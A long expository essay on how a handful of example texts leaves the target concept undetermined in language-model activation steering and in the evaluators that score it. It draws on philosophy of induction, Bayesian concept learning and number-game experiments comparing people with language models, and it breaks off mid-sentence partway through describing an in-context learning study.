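# How a few examples leave a target concept undetermined in activation steering and its evaluation

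## Exemplars, steering vectors and evaluators

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state. This shifts the output, making it more formal, for example, or more like a particular author's writing. Researchers usually build the vector from texts that show the behaviour they want, then score the new output to see whether the steering worked. Sometimes those texts are the only statement of the target. Any handful of texts has many features in common, so the vector may capture one of them and the scoring method may measure another, while the person who chose the texts had a third in mind.

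### Defining a target by examples

Philosophers call a definition ostensive when it works by pointing at an instance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), someone looks at a bush and declares, "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". This can succeed even if the branch holds many insects, as long as the speaker can see only one. Defining a general kind this way is harder, because every instance belongs to many kinds. *Just Like This* (2026), a paper on instructing software by demonstration, describes a hand tracing an arc. The movement might specify a path, how far something should open, or only a pace, depending on what the user is asking for.

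People use examples because they often recognise what they want before they can describe it. A materials scientist may struggle to explain why one structure in a long list looks promising, and a film editor may keep one take in ten without being able to state the rule. *The Steering Budget* (Rajendran, 2026) distinguishes two ways of instructing a generative model: telling, which means adjusting a control such as a prompt, and showing, which means providing examples and asking for more like them. Its experiments use generators of images and crystal structures, but the reasons for showing also apply to text.

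With language models, the usual case is writing style. Yang and Carpuat (2025) observe in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* that users may feel a text "sounds like me" but lack the technical terms to explain why. Descriptions also lose information, so a list of adjectives such as "clear, concise, persuasive" may move a text away from its old style without bringing it to the new one. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) add in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* that a writer's identity lies in how word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and perspective interact, which no single attribute such as formality can capture.

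An exemplar is one of the examples that define a target in this way. Rajendran holds that a request for "more like these" finds what the exemplars share without anyone naming it. But the exemplars share more than one thing, so the request doesn't determine which of them is the target.

An invented case shows why they rarely do. Suppose that a person picks out eight short notes by one writer and asks a model for "writing like this". One of the notes reads:

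> I sold the boat on Tuesday. It went for less than I hoped. The sea was flat all morning.

All eight notes use short sentences, understate a loss, mention the sea and are written in the first person. The person is sure the notes belong together but cannot say what they have in common.

### Concepts as rules

We can state the problem exactly by treating a concept as a rule that sorts all possible cases. The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, for whom a concept was a function that maps every argument to a truth-value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gottlob Frege*). Here the arguments are texts. If $X$ is the set of all texts, a concept is a function $c: X \to \{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the texts that fall under it and 0 to the rest.

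A candidate concept is any such rule that agrees with all the exemplars. For the eight notes $e_1, \dots, e_8$ that means $c(e_i) = 1$ for every $i$. "Uses short sentences" is a candidate, and so is "understates a loss". So are "mentions the sea in the first person" and a great many rules that nobody would think of. They give the same verdict on the eight notes and part company elsewhere. Consider a new text:

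> The sea took my boat. I screamed until I had no voice. I have lost everything. I will never be happy again.

This text fits the rule "uses short sentences" but not the rule "understates a loss". A test case that fits one candidate concept but not another is a separating input. This one is also a near miss, a case that shares all but one of the exemplars' features. It has short sentences, mentions the sea and uses the first person, but the writer understates nothing.

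The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" is extensionally adequate for George Washington but not intensionally adequate, because someone else might have held the office first. A definition that agrees with the target concept on the eight exemplars meets a weaker standard than either, because it may differ from the target on any other text.

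When a learner has seen only the eight notes, how it treats the ninth text depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some candidate concepts to others that fit the data equally well. One reader may decide that the concept is the sea, because that reader notices subject matter first, while another may decide that it is the notes' restraint. A language model has its own inductive bias, which need not match either reader's.

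### Building a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the method as adding a learned bias to the activations when the model is used, without changing the model's parameters.

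The usual construction needs two sets of texts. One holds the exemplars. The other is the contrast set, made up of negative or neutral texts whose activations the researcher subtracts from those of the exemplars. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, set out the standard formula, which a lighter notation makes easier to read. Let $m_E$ be the mean of the activations at one chosen layer over all the exemplars, $m_C$ the mean at the same layer over the contrast set, and $h$ the activations at that layer while the model writes. The steering vector $v$ and the changed activations $h'$ are then:

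$$v = m_E - m_C$$

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The first line subtracts the average over the contrast set from the average over the exemplars. The second multiplies the result by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activations at that layer while the model writes. If the exemplars average 5 at one position and the contrast texts average 2, the vector's value there is 3, and a strength of 2 adds 6 to the activation at that position.

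In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) tried to elicit behaviours that are "not well-defined" but that a set of examples can capture. One of their example sets consisted of fantasy stories. Without steering, Llama-2 7B continued a story about a boy kicking a football with the boy's plan to turn professional. When they added the fantasy vector at layer 25 with a strength of 3, the boy came in to report a strange creature in the garden, which was a magical fairy.

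In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a close counterpart to the eight notes. They took texts by one user and had GPT-3.5 answer the same prompts in its own neutral style. They recorded the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat at the last token of each text, averaged the differences between the user's version and the neutral one, and added the resulting vector at every token Llama generated. Steering worked best at the middle and later layers. A negative strength pushed the output away from the user's style, and too large a strength disrupted the writing.

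*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common ways to compute a steering vector, among them Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, and Representation Engineering, which takes the direction along which the differences between pairs vary most. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, analysed the difference of means when each exemplar has a partner in the contrast set, with activations $h_+$ and $h_-$. They proved that the mean difference is the fixed vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$, so no other constant shift brings the contrast texts closer, on average, to their partners. But this shift includes every systematic difference between the two sets, whether or not it belongs to the target concept.

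Jorgensen and colleagues' explanation of why averaging works supports the same conclusion. They treat each activation as the sum of a part that the exemplars share, an offset common to everything the model processes, and a remainder specific to the text. Over many texts the remainders cancel, and subtracting the average activation for general text removes the offset, leaving what the exemplars share. In the invented example, the notes share short sentences, understatement, the sea and the first person, so all four can remain, in proportions that depend on the contrast set. Because there are only eight notes, some of their incidental features will probably remain too.

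### Four kinds of evaluator

An evaluator is whatever scores the steered output for the target. A classifier is a model trained on labelled texts to assign a category; Jorgensen and colleagues used one for positive sentiment and another for toxicity. A similarity measure compares the output with the exemplars numerically. Yang and Carpuat, for instance, used a model trained to represent authorship to turn both into vectors, then took the cosine of the angle between them. A language-model judge marks the output according to written instructions. In *AxBench*, a comparison of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), the judge gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. People can also rate or compare the outputs. Tran and colleagues' annotators preferred the team's steered rewrites to those of a rival system in 114 of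 the 185 comparisons that did not end in a tie.

Each of these evaluators needs some source for the target concept. A classifier gets it from the labels of its training texts, which may have been collected for another purpose. Wu and colleagues could give their judge a description of the target because every concept in their benchmark starts as one. "Writing like this" has no such description, so either somebody writes one, which means choosing among the candidate concepts, or the judge has to infer the concept from the eight notes. A human reader who did not choose the notes is in the same position.

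### Intended, steered and measured concepts

Steering and its evaluation therefore involve three concepts. The intended concept is what the person who chose the exemplars has in mind. That person may not be able to put it into words, but it shows in their judgments of new texts. The steered concept is what the steering vector makes the model's outputs express. The measured concept is what the evaluator's scores actually track.

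Suppose that the person wants understated loss, but the vector produces short sentences and the evaluator responds to short sentences too. The model writes texts about parking and lunch that score very well, and the person would reject all of them. Or suppose that the vector does produce understated loss, set in kitchens and offices, while the evaluator responds to the sea. The scores are poor, and a researcher who trusts them discards a vector that did what the person wanted. In both cases, all eight notes fit all three concepts, so a check on the notes would have found nothing wrong. Unless the model copies the notes, the evaluator scores new texts, and the candidate concepts can differ in which of these fit them. A vector can also steer toward something that is not a candidate concept because the exemplars lack it, such as the broken text that results from too much steering strength.

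In practice, a steering vector can capture something other than the intended concept, or more than it. Wang and colleagues warn that exemplars and contrast texts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary or answer format, and that the vector may encode these differences instead of the concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a logical inference task in which success on one class of item nearly always meant answering "contradiction", so a vector meant to capture reasoning should be expected to capture a preference for that label. In a milder case, Jorgensen and colleagues wanted GPT-2 Small to continue toxic comments in a non-toxic way. They built one vector from ordinary non-toxic comments and another from texts full of love. Both reduced toxicity, but only the second also made the output markedly more positive,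 because its source texts were affectionate as well as non-toxic.

Researchers can try to identify the steered concept directly. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), a language model compares steered and unsteered answers to the same general instructions and names the most prominent concept that appears only in the steered ones. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used a related technique to teach a model a new word from examples without changing anything else in the model. They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model replied "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", which is close to the intended concept but not the same, since a wrong answer can be complete and coherent.

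In the study by Tran and colleagues, the measured concept differed from the intended one. They scored rewrites by their similarity to a target author's text, and a simple prompt asking the model to imitate the author scored best. On Reddit posts, with a Llama model, the prompt reached 0.849 on one measure of authorship, against 0.656 for the team's own steering method. It did so largely by copying the author's words. Its overlap with the exemplar was 0.591, against 0.039 for steering. The team had measured copying separately, so it was able to set those scores aside.

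Agreement between the steered and measured concepts also doesn't show that either is the intended one when both come from the same source. Wu and colleagues use one difference-of-means vector both to steer the model, by adding it to the activations, and to detect the concept, by multiplying it with a text's activations. They test the two uses separately, checking detection against labelled texts and steering with a judge. If someone instead scored steered outputs with the same vector that steered them, the outputs would probably score high whichever candidate concept the vector had captured.

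## Logical and statistical arguments that examples leave a concept open

### Counting the concepts that fit

Candidate concepts are easier to count for numbers than for texts. Suppose a concept is any set of whole numbers from 1 to 100. There are $2^{100}$ such sets, since each number is either in or out. If someone names 16, 8, 2 and 64 as members, each of the other 96 numbers could still be in or out, so $2^{96}$ sets fit the examples, or about 79 billion billion billion.

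Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a rule gives one of $k$ labels to each of $n$ cases, and a learner has seen the labels of $m$ cases, then exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit those labels. On any unseen case, these rules split evenly among the $k$ labels. Therefore 32 is in half of the $2^{96}$ sets, and so is 87. If every set counts equally, the four examples give no reason to think that 32 is more likely than 87 to be a member.

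Most of these sets are arbitrary collections that nobody would have in mind, but the ambiguity remains without them. The eight notes all have short sentences, an understated loss, the sea and the first person. If the only candidate concepts are those that require one or more of these four features, such as "short sentences" or "short sentences and the sea", there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ candidates, because each feature is either required or not and at least one must be. All 15 fit all eight notes. Any number of further notes of the same kind would leave all 15 in place, because each new note would also have all four features.

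If the rules may also use "or" and "not", the number rises sharply. Four features divide texts into 16 types, and all eight notes belong to one type. A rule can include or exclude each of the other 15 types, so $2^{15}$, or 32,768, rules fit. Variety among the examples narrows the choice, not their number. One more note that belonged with the others but left out the sea would rule out the eight of the 15 feature combinations that require the sea.

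### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this point with the concepts green and grue in lectures given in London in 1953. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The two concepts therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after $t$.

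David Hume held that past regularities create habits of expectation, and that predictions are sound when they follow those habits. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) objects that we can find regularities anywhere but only some of them create habits, and that Hume didn't distinguish these from the rest. For example, partway through a lecture, every word the audience has heard came before the final sentence, but nobody expects this to be true of every word still to come.

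Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it to make predictions that came out right. "Green" has a long record of such predictions and "grue" has none, so "all emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue" where the two conflict. On this view, whether an induction is valid depends on how people have used language.

Entrenchment rules out grue, but it does little to settle which concept the eight notes are meant to illustrate. Readers have sorted writing by subject, tone and sentence length for centuries, so "mentions the sea", "understates a loss" and "uses short sentences" are all well entrenched. The rivals that matter in practice are ordinary concepts like these. Entrenchment also depends on how a community has described things in the past, so learners with different histories could reach different concepts by Goodman's test.

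Another reply is that green is simpler, because the definition of grue needs an "or" and a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Call a thing bleen if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker green is the concept that needs a date. The philosopher Richard Swinburne found a difference that doesn't depend on the starting vocabulary: a person can tell whether an emerald is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue. This may well be right about emeralds, but it doesn't help to choose between the sea and short sentences, since a reader can check a text for either without knowing when it was written.

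### Simplicity and the choice of language

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction formalizes the appeal to simplicity by giving more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. But a program's length depends on the programming language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this the theory's main limitation, because one could choose the language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed length to any program, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but eight exemplars may be far too few for that to help.

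Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any preference among hypotheses can pass for a preference for simplicity, because some code gives the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses a learner prefers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this that the choice of description language is part of the inductive bias. Favouring functions that are simple by some mathematical measure is therefore a substantive assumption about which models are good.

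A small example from Ebtekar and colleagues makes the difficulty concrete. It uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. An unknown function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. What does it give at 0? The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which gives 0. But the function

$$g(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits equally well, because the added product is zero at all three points, and it gives 9 at 0. The second function looks rigged, and it is tempting to say that it comes from a larger and more flexible family. Yet each of the two belongs to a family of exactly 361 functions, so family size doesn't separate them. A preference for low powers of $x$ would, but that preference does badly on other easy rules, such as "round down to a multiple of ten".

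Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring hypotheses that are easy to reach from the information a learner already has, rather than those that are simplest in absolute terms. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. This is an attractive account of good prediction, but it makes the bias depend on the learner. If the person who chose the notes and the model that imitates them start from different information, both could follow the method correctly and still arrive at different concepts.

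### Whether the chooser's intention settles every case

The arguments so far assume that the chooser has a definite concept in mind and that only the learner is in doubt about it. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke drew an argument against that assumption from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Kripke invented an operation called quus, which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In his example, a person who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57, answers 125, and insists that this answer fits what they have always meant by "plus". Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes this true. Perhaps they meant quus all along, in which case the answer should have been 5.

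The person's past sums can't settle which operation they meant, since all of them fit both. A rule they recite to themselves, such as "put the two heaps together and count", can't settle it either, because the sceptic can find an equally odd reading of "count". Kripke argued that their disposition to answer 125, even before anyone asked, doesn't help. A person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and they include dispositions to make mistakes, so they can't be what makes an answer correct. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that no fact about an individual fixes what they meant, and that we call answers correct only against the background of a community that agrees on them.

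Many philosophers reject this conclusion, but a much weaker claim is enough to matter for exemplars. Other people can learn about the intended concept only from the chooser's judgments of new texts, and the chooser may have no settled judgment about some of them. Examples might be a poem about a dried-up lake, or a shopping list that leaves out, without comment, the favourite biscuits of someone who has died. The chooser didn't have to decide whether such texts belong with the eight notes when picking them, and may hesitate when asked, or say yes on Monday and no on Friday.

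When the chooser has no firm opinion about some texts, a function with gaps represents the intended concept more accurately. It assigns 1 to some texts, 0 to others and no value to the rest. If two candidate concepts differ only in the gaps, neither is a mistake about what the chooser meant. To show that a steering vector has missed the intended concept, a researcher needs a text on which the chooser has a firm opinion. An evaluator's confident score for a text in a gap does not measure the chooser's intention.

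### Version spaces

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell based a learning method on the set of surviving concepts. The learner begins with a hypothesis space, which holds every concept it can consider. Murphy (2006) explains in *Bayesian concept learning* that the version space is the part of the hypothesis space consistent with the examples, and that it shrinks as more examples arrive. Mitchell's method tracks the version space by its two boundaries, the most specific and the most general concepts that still fit.

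For the eight notes, suppose the hypothesis space contains the 15 combinations of the four features, plus the concept that requires no features and so covers every text. The most specific concept consistent with the notes requires all four features, and the most general covers every text. A target made up only of positive examples can't rule out the most general concept, however many examples it includes, because only a negative example can show that a concept is too broad.

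A new text can be judged by how many of the surviving concepts cover it, leaving out the one that covers everything. All 15 remaining concepts cover a text that has all four features. The near miss about the lost boat lacks only the understatement, and seven concepts cover it while eight don't. These counts are informative only because the hypothesis space is small. If it held every possible rule, exactly half of the surviving rules would cover each unseen text, by the counting result of Ebtekar and colleagues.

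A hypothesis space can also be too small to contain the target concept. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warn that an unsuitable language for describing concepts may make a new concept impossible to describe and therefore to learn. They suggest ways for a program to extend its own language. In the case of the notes, the chooser might have in mind that the writer never mentions whoever used to share the boat. No combination of the four features expresses this, so a learner confined to them would settle on a different concept with no sign that it was wrong.

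### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, extend the tied vote to every possible method of learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time.

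Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, a researcher who uses cross-validation, testing several methods on held-out data and keeping the best, has no better justification than one who keeps the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) adds that scientists' fondness for cross-validation must correspond to an assumption about which problems are likely to arise in the world.

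Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute the claim of equivalence. It relies on giving all eight histories the same probability, which means that the first two mornings have no bearing on the third. This amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and nobody has given a good reason to accept that assumption. The theorems still show that no method that takes only data as input can do well in every situation, so each such method has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms also take a set of hypotheses from the user, and theorists can then prove that an algorithm does well relative to that set. This reading of the theorems seems right, and it makes the user responsible for the choice of hypotheses.

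Eight notes can still be useful under these theorems, and some ways of building a steering vector can still be better than others, because the concepts people have in mind are a tiny and uneven selection from all possible rules. A method with a bias that suits this selection will beat one without it, but that bias can't come from the notes.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience can't supply the missing bias, because learning which concepts tend to come up is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies one level higher. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that determines its response to every input. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that respond correctly survive. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, then after three days the survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth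 day they do no better than chance. Selection, or training, can strengthen an initial bias but can't create one. This argument concerns ultimate justification and leaves open whether a model trained on human writing has come to share people's biases.

### The size principle

Counting the concepts that fit the examples treats them all alike. *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) shows how a learner can do better by considering how probable the examples would be under each concept. The thesis opens with a number game, in which a learner sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers belong to it. Most people who see 16, 8, 2 and 64 settle on powers of two. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a shorter paper by Tenenbaum, notes that this rule is "in no way logically implied by the data", which are equally consistent with "even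 numbers".

Let $h$ be a concept, $|h|$ the number of its members, and $X$ a set of $n$ examples. The prior $p(h)$ is how probable the learner thinks $h$ before seeing any examples. If someone draws each example at random from the members of $h$, with every member equally likely, the probability of drawing one particular member is $1/|h|$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $h$ after the examples is then

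$$p(h \mid X) \;\propto\; p(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

for every $h$ that contains all the examples, and zero for the rest. The second factor is the likelihood. Tenenbaum calls its effect the size principle: smaller concepts gain on larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Murphy works through the four numbers. There are six powers of two in the range, leaving out 1, and 50 even numbers. The likelihood is $(1/6)^4$ for powers of two and $(1/50)^4$ for even numbers, so the examples favour powers of two by $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800 to 1. If the concept were "even numbers", it would be a remarkable coincidence that all four draws happened to be powers of two. The same calculation for some other concepts gives these figures:

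| Concept | Members | Likelihood compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 16 and 64 only | 4 | about 5 times as high |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | about 2 times as high |
| Powers of two | 6 | the same |
| Even numbers | 50 | about 4,800 times lower |
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | about 77,000 times lower |

The likelihood of "powers of two except 32" is $(6/5)^4$, or about 2, times that of "powers of two", because it guarantees that 32 will be absent from the four examples. For any set of examples, the concept with the highest likelihood is the one that contains only those examples. The size principle alone would therefore never lead a learner to accept a new case, and only the prior gives the learner a reason to reject odd concepts. A learner who starts out thinking plain powers of two 100 times as probable as the version without 32 will still favour them by about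 48 to 1 after the four examples. More data could overturn this preference. Twenty random draws with no 32 among them would raise the likelihood ratio from about 2 to about 38.

The prior differs between learners and shifts with context. Murphy remarks that a child and a mathematics professor will reach different answers from the same numbers. A person told that 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 follow an arithmetic rule may think 400 is a likely member and 1183 an unlikely one. The same person would reverse both judgments if told that the numbers are healthy cholesterol levels.

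Tenenbaum's learner judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. After the single example 16, the size principle favours powers of two over even numbers by only about 8 to 1, and many other concepts keep some probability, so the judgments are graded. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) lists a few of the concepts that fit 16, among them "numbers ending in 6" and "97 and 16". The paper's own model also includes a small probability that an example comes from anywhere in the range, regardless of the concept, so a concept that misses one example becomes less probable but is not ruled out.

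### Exemplars that somebody picked

The figure of 4,800 to 1 assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept, which Murphy calls strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks numbers without regard to the concept and then labels each as a member or not. Four powers of two in a row would still be surprising, but the surprise would be about how the numbers were picked, not about the concept. Every concept that fits the examples then has a likelihood of 1, so the concept's size makes no difference. Murphy considers three concepts that fit the four numbers: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers below 100. If these are equally probable at the start, 88 belongs to the concept with probability 2/3 and 87 with probability 1/3, and a hundred more powers of two would change neither figure.

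A person who picks out eight notes does neither of these things. They choose from whatever texts they have, for their own reasons, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose first that a learner assumes random draws from all texts, and that each of the four shared features occurs in half of all texts, independently of the others. The concept that requires all four features then covers an eighth as many texts as "understates a loss", so eight notes favour it by $8^8$, or nearly 17 million to 1. The learner becomes almost certain that the sea is part of the concept, although the person who chose the notes cares only about the understatement.

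Now suppose that the writer lived in a harbour town and that nine in ten of their understated notes mention the sea. If the chooser drew eight notes at random from the understated ones in that pile, and all eight mention the sea, this favours adding the sea to the concept by only $(10/9)^8$, or about 2.3 to 1. The eight notes are the same in both calculations, but they come from different piles, and a reader can't tell from the notes which pile they came from.

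Deliberate choice can also make examples more informative than random ones. A helpful teacher who had even numbers in mind would include a number like 34 to show that the concept is wider than powers of two. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can therefore infer more from the absence of such a number than if the examples were random. But a person who writes down the first even numbers that come to mind might well produce 2, 8, 16 and 64, and then the absence is only weak evidence for powers of two. The size principle gives the right odds only to a learner who knows how the examples were chosen.

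### What remains for experiment

The counting arguments apply to any learner, whether it is a person reading the notes, a program averaging activations or a classifier scoring the output. Examples alone never determine a single concept, so a learner that settles on one has relied on a bias that didn't come from the examples. The proofs don't establish how often two learners will disagree. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that people can easily teach each other by pointing to examples because their standards of similarity are much alike. Two learners with the same bias will take the same concept from the same eight notes, even though neither could justify the choice from the notes. Finding out whether people share a bias with a steering vector, or with the evaluator that scores its output, requires testing them on inputs for which the candidate concepts give different answers.

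## Experiments that give people and language models the same ambiguous examples

### People and o1-mini in the number game

The number game suits this kind of experiment because a researcher can list the plausible concepts in advance and then ask about every number from 1 to 100. The psychologists Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published a large dataset of human answers in 2016. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, the dataset covers 575 American participants and 25,499 questions, with about ten answers to each. In a typical question, participants are told that a program has produced 63 and 43, and they judge whether it is likely to produce 24 next.

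Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same task to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They used all 255 sets of examples from the human data, each containing one to four numbers. For each set, they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged its answers over ten runs. They then compared both the people and the model to a Bayesian learner like Tenenbaum's. Its hypotheses were mathematical rules, such as "even numbers", and intervals, such as "20 to 30".

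Bazigaran and Sohn measured the gap between two patterns of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average gap from the Bayesian learner was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. They then adjusted the learner's rule bias, the share of its prior that goes to rules instead of intervals, to fit each set of answers. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so the learner fitted to o1-mini gives intervals no weight. The adjustment only reduced the gaps to 0.30 and 0.49, so a stronger preference for rules explains little of the difference.

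Most of the difference came from sets with a single example. Given one number, such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some related to it by a rule like "multiples of 5". The model accepted few numbers besides the one given. With more examples, its answers moved toward the Bayesian learner's, and with four they were about as close to the learner's as people's answers were.

Bazigaran and Sohn traced this to how the model chooses among concepts. Of the versions they tried, a learner that ignores the prior and picks the single concept with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best (0.42) and people worst (0.66). Likelihood is highest for the narrowest concept, so such a learner can't generalize from a single number. People's answers looked more like an average over many concepts. The fit to people was also slightly better (0.33) when the learner ignored concept sizes, so people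 may not treat examples as random draws in the way the size principle assumes.

### What the Bayesian learner misses about people

These gaps are measured against a mathematical model of people, which has its own faults. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a neural network to imitate the classic Bayesian learner, then trained it further on human answers to 178 of the 255 sets. On 51 unseen sets, the network's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the human answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian learner. The network began as a near-copy of the Bayesian learner, so the changes from training on human answers show where that learner goes wrong.

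For 66 and 78, one of the unseen sets, the Bayesian learner gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly missed the multiples of 6 or found them less compelling, and the retrained network's answers correspond to a probability of 0.46 for even numbers. For 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian learner gives "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89. People also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and everything in the eighties, though even the retrained network failed to predict that they would accept the eighties.

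Some of those rules don't fit every example, since 80 doesn't end in 8 and 8 isn't in the eighties. People were apparently willing to use a rule that covers only some of the examples, so the concept a person takes from them need not be a candidate concept. Lake and colleagues also tried changing only the prior probability of each of the Bayesian learner's 5,084 concepts, which raised the correlation to just 0.67. When they also fitted to the data how likely each concept makes each number, the correlation reached 0.78. This suggests that people differ from the learner mainly in how loosely they apply concepts, and less in which concepts they find plausible.

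The order of the examples matters to people too. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment by Thaker and colleagues in which people saw the same seven numbers in one of two orders. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first, followed by 24, 21, 36 and 39, tended to settle on numbers around 30. Those who saw 31 second to last settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. People anchored more strongly on the early numbers when they also had to hold three unrelated numbers in memory.

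The order of the exemplars can't bias a steering vector made by averaging if a program runs each exemplar through the model separately, because the mean of the activations is the same in any order. A person who reads the eight notes one after another could therefore form a different concept from the one in the vector just because the three notes most focused on the sea came first.

### Newer models on the same task

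o1-mini is an old model, so its failure to generalize from one number may not carry over to current ones. Bazigaran and Sohn found even less systematic answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, which are also old. More recently, in *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments, including the number game, into a common format and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

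In one number-game question, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the target was 41. Only two of the 11 participants thought 41 likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it in all ten of their runs, reasoning that the examples were all odd. Wu and colleagues picked this question because the disagreement was so large, so it can't be used to estimate how often such disagreements occur. But it shows that a strong preference for a compact rule can persist in much more capable models.

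Across all the text experiments in *CogGym*, the best model's average answers had a squared correlation of 0.59 with people's. The squared correlation between two halves of the human participants was 0.93, after a correction for the smaller groups. Larger models came closer to people. But a low correlation doesn't make a model wrong. Ellis found in 2023 that GPT-4's answers in the number game were very different from people's, but pointed out that there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. The difference matters when the target is a person's concept, as it is when someone picks exemplars by intuition.

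Three further results from Wu and colleagues bear on the use of a language model as a judge:

- Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people, or fail to, on the same experiments. Replacing one judge with another may therefore repeat the same misreading, and agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either has the chooser's concept.
- Repeated runs of a model vary much less than a group of people does. The spread of GPT-5.2's answers was 72% of the human spread, and that of Claude Opus was only 10%, so ten runs of a judge are a poor substitute for ten readers.
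- Models predicted the spread of human answers better than they reproduced it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median gap from the human distribution fell from 0.29 to 0.11 when Wu and colleagues asked it to estimate how people would answer instead of sampling its own answers.

### Two features that predict the label equally well

Candidate concepts are easy to list when the examples are numbers, but the examples used in steering are texts. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built a comparable test from real reviews, comments and questions. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Each prompt contained eight texts labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. In one case, the texts labelled 1 were all positive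 film reviews and those labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject matter.

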